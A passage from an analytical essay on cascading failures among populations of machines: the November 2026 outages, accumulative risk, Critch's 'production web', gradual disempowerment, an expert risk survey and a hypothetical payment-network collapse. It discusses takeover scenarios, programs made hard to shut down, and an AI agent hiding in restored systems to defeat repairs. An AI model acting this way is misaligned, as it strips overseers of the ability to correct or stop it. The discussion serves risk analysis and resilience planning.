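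Populations can also collapse before they reach a balance, as some of the simulated communities in the Gaia debate did. The balance argument suggests that many conflicts between machines will stop short of collapse, but it can't rule out collapse in any particular case.

### The outages of November 2026

In the middle of November 2026, several large American organisations had serious technical failures within six days.

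| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services, for nearly a day | A software bug, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | FAA | Communications and radar feeds | An overload after a contractor installed a router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Banking transactions | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Online services | An internal update |
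| 17 November | National Security Agency | A classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert had suggested a different explanation, in which "super intelligence" was writing and repairing its own code and had set off a ripple of changes that older systems could not handle. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that Mullin offered no technical evidence and did not identify any AI program involved.

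Mullin used the term "super intelligence" because President Trump had ordered that AI be called that, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). He was not claiming that a machine more intelligent than people had caused the outages.

Microsoft said it had found no sign that AI or a cyberattack was involved. The cause of the FAA failure is less certain. Officials traced the overload to a router in Arkansas that was making about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted 17 of the agency's 22 en-route traffic centres. But the router manufacturer's parent company said the equipment was working as configured, and four days after the failure the Transportation Secretary said the root cause was still unclear.

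The number of reported outages also partly reflected how much attention outages were getting. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* examined a list of 13 reported failures. Nine organisations had confirmed a fault, while the other four entries relied on user complaints. Two of the banks on the list said their systems were running normally.

Even so, the week was probably the worst run of outages in 13 years, according to an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan described in TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026). One security executive told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures were unlikely to be a coincidence and pointed to something the systems shared. The ranking alone can't rule out coincidence, since some week has to be the worst in any 13 years.

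AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said they came from many organisations repairing and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner said AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations had to fix them "often all at once". If so, the outages would be an example of common exposure, because they shared a cause in the rush to install updates and one organisation's failure need not have caused another's.

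The sceptics are right that there is little evidence for blaming AI for these failures, but some of them still involved harmful interaction between simple machines. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the servers in one group stopped responding as they became overloaded. Overload can spread from one server to the next without any of them being intelligent. Suppose ten servers share their work equally and each is 85% busy. If one fails, the other nine take on its work and are each 94% busy. If another fails, the remaining eight have 6% more work than they can handle, and they start to fail too.

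### Small harms that add up

The outages caused no lasting breakdown, but repeated disruption might leave a society less able to cope with the next shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. A decisive catastrophe would be a sudden event, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms would gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived caused a permanent collapse.

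For example, convincing fakes might lead people to distrust the news, while frequent cyberattacks used up hospitals' budgets. If an epidemic then began, people might ignore official warnings and hospitals might be unable to treat everyone who fell ill. None of these problems alone would be a catastrophe.

Harms build up only if they arrive faster than people can repair the damage. Suppose an electricity company needs three weeks to repair the damage from each cyberattack. If attacks come every four weeks, the company finishes each repair before the next attack. If they come every two weeks, its backlog grows by a week's work with each attack and reaches six months' work after a year, even though the attacks never get worse.

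Disruption can also make a system stronger, as when regulators introduced trading pauses after the 2010 flash crash. To support the accumulative hypothesis, researchers would have to show that important systems are taking longer to recover or failing under smaller shocks. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other research. Until someone measures them, it will be hard to tell whether a society is coping or close to collapse.

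This route does not require advanced AI. Less capable systems can cause the disinformation, surveillance, job losses and automated cyberattacks on Kasirzadeh's list of harms. But many of these harms come from people misusing AI rather than from machines affecting one another, and the most important interaction is between weakened institutions. The hypothesis therefore supports only part of the claim about populations of machines.

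### Processes that continue whoever takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes another way harm could last, through a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to continue whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up.

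Critch's main example is a fictional "production web". Companies adopt software that can do managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another and replace their remaining workers with software and robots. Because they sell people plenty of cheap goods, it is hard to show that they are doing harm. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

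In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks and governments try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. All the versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure, since a company that slowed down would lose its customers to rivals. Making one company or AI system safe would therefore not be enough, so Critch also recommends reducing the pressure to compete.

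The three stories are not independent evidence, because Critch wrote all of them to illustrate the same idea. They also assume that nobody fully understands the aims of the companies' software. If the software faithfully served the companies' owners, it would have a reason to protect the air and water the owners need. Competing companies might still each leave the cost of this protection to others, but governments have dealt with some problems of this kind by setting rules for every company. Critch also mentions evidence that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

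These stories require very capable machines that run companies, improve their own software and operate factories that can make almost anything. A single system that could do all this would probably count as advanced AI, and a network of systems, judged as a whole, might too. The same competitive pressure can affect much simpler machines, but they could not produce the ending that Critch describes.

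### When people have less to withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) also describes a loss of control without a decisive event. According to the summary in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), economies, states and cultures have so far needed people's labour, thought and consent. This gives ordinary people some power, since they can strike, buy from someone else or vote a government out. These checks may weaken as AI takes over the work.

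If people operate 70 of a port's 100 cranes, a strike stops most of the port's work, but if they operate only five, it hardly matters. The kind of work also matters, because a few harbour pilots could still close the port if no ship could enter without them.

This argument weakens the sceptics' point about dependence, because people can cut off machines' supplies only while machines need people to provide them. If machines also ran the power stations and repaired one another, a few owners might still be able to switch them off, but most people would have no supplies or repairs to withhold.

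For this to happen, AI would have to be good enough to replace people in most important jobs. Many specialised systems, each replacing people in a different job, could do this without any single advanced system. But machines that could do only a small share of the work would leave people with most of their power.

Ulrich's 2026 scenarios describe populations of software that gain money, people's attachment and legal leverage without general intelligence. For example, a company might sell simple companion programs that lonely people come to love. Subscriptions would pay for their servers, users would protest any plan to shut the programs down, and long contracts would make a shutdown expensive. The programs could become hard to remove even if none of them could plan ahead.

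Existing chatbots may be capable enough for this. But people would still own the company, and a court could freeze its accounts or cancel its contracts. A lasting loss of control would require many such populations to become so useful or popular that no government dared to act against them.

### How experts rate the risk

Some warnings about groups of machines concern systems much more capable than those that would exist before advanced AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned about swarms of such AI agents. Large numbers of these agents could be dangerous, but if the same number of simpler agents would not be, the warning supports limits on what agents can do as well as on how many there are.

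Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, including "multi-agent risks". This category covered conflict and collusion between AI systems, cascading failures, selection pressures and new security weaknesses. The experts completed up to three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, they estimated how much harm it would cause over the next five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

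The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor were they among the five chosen most often when each expert picked the three risks that worried them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of experts' lists, so the experts did not strongly agree on what to worry about.

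A risk outside the top five could still be serious. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with reasonable precautions. But the study's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about ten times the estimated cost of NotPetya, and a society could recover from a loss of that size.

The ranking may also understate the importance of interaction. One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. If a group of agents carried out a cyberattack, for example, an expert might count the harm under cyberattacks. Another expert feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong.

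However, the estimates may be too high overall. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. The experts also answered before the July 2026 incident, which might have changed some of their minds. The study didn't ask separately about simple and highly capable machines, so it can't show how much of the danger would exist before advanced AI.

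### Losing a payment network

In November 2026 a software bug slowed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026), but people could still use other banks. A failure of the network that connects the banks would be more serious.

Suppose a country makes 100 million electronic payments a day, 70 million of them through one network. Each bank has a program that looks for fraud and learns from the other banks' warnings. One program wrongly blocks a supermarket chain. The others treat the block as evidence of fraud and block the chain too, then start flagging its suppliers and customers as possible fraud. Soon most payments fail, although no program is very intelligent and each is doing what its bank wants.

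This failure would be easy to detect because millions of customers would complain within minutes. A less noticeable fault could do more lasting damage. If a program sent one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, it would misdirect 7,000 payments a day. After 30 days there would be 210,000 errors, and if the network kept backups for only two weeks, every backup would contain some of them. The network would need other records, such as the banks' own, to work out who was owed what.

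A shutdown would mean switching off the fraud checks or the whole network. Switching off the checks would let some thieves through, but it would also break the loop between the banks' programs. However, no single bank controls all the checks. If nobody had the authority to order a shutdown, the banks might spend days arguing about who should pay for the fraud.

**Substitution** would keep people supplied in the meantime, but it could also make the substitute fail. A second network normally carries the other 30 million payments and can handle 50 million. If everyone switches to it, it receives 100 million, so at least half of them fail. If shops' machines respond to each failed attempt by making two more, the reproduction number of failed attempts is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the overload can continue indefinitely. Similarly, redirected traffic contributed to Microsoft's outage by adding to the load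 on its servers.

Shops could prevent this by limiting retries and accepting electronic payments only for food, fuel and medicine. They could also take cash or let regular customers pay later. These measures would fail if they shared a weakness with the main network. A security specialist told TechRadar that a handful of cloud, identity and payment platforms support many everyday services. If the main and backup payment networks used the same service to check customers' identities, a fault in that service would stop them both.

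Recovery would take longer than fixing the fault. Suppose an outage delays 10 million wage and bill payments a day, and the repaired network can process 10 million payments a day on top of its usual load. It would clear the backlog from a three-day outage in three days, but after a month-long outage it would need another month, and some businesses would have run out of money by then. Repairs also depend on payments, because engineers need to buy fuel and suppliers want to be paid. A government could help by guaranteeing these payments.

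The damage would be most likely to last if several of these safeguards failed together. Suppose each of the four stages has a 10% chance of failing badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four stages fail is one in 10,000. But if a shared weakness raises each later stage's chance of failing to 50% once detection has failed, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 80. Separate backups, manual controls and independent suppliers are therefore valuable even when rarely used.

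More capable machines would matter most during recovery. A simple program that caused the fault would behave the same way after a restart, so engineers could study and remove it. An AI agent that hid in the restored system and changed its methods could make the network fail again after each repair. Engineers might then have to rebuild the network on new equipment.

A month without electronic payments could cause hunger and deaths, especially in cities where few people keep cash. It would count as the breakdown of a vital system. The loss would become permanent only if people could neither repair the network nor build another. A country that still had its engineers and reliable records of who owned what could start again with a simpler network, or with paper.
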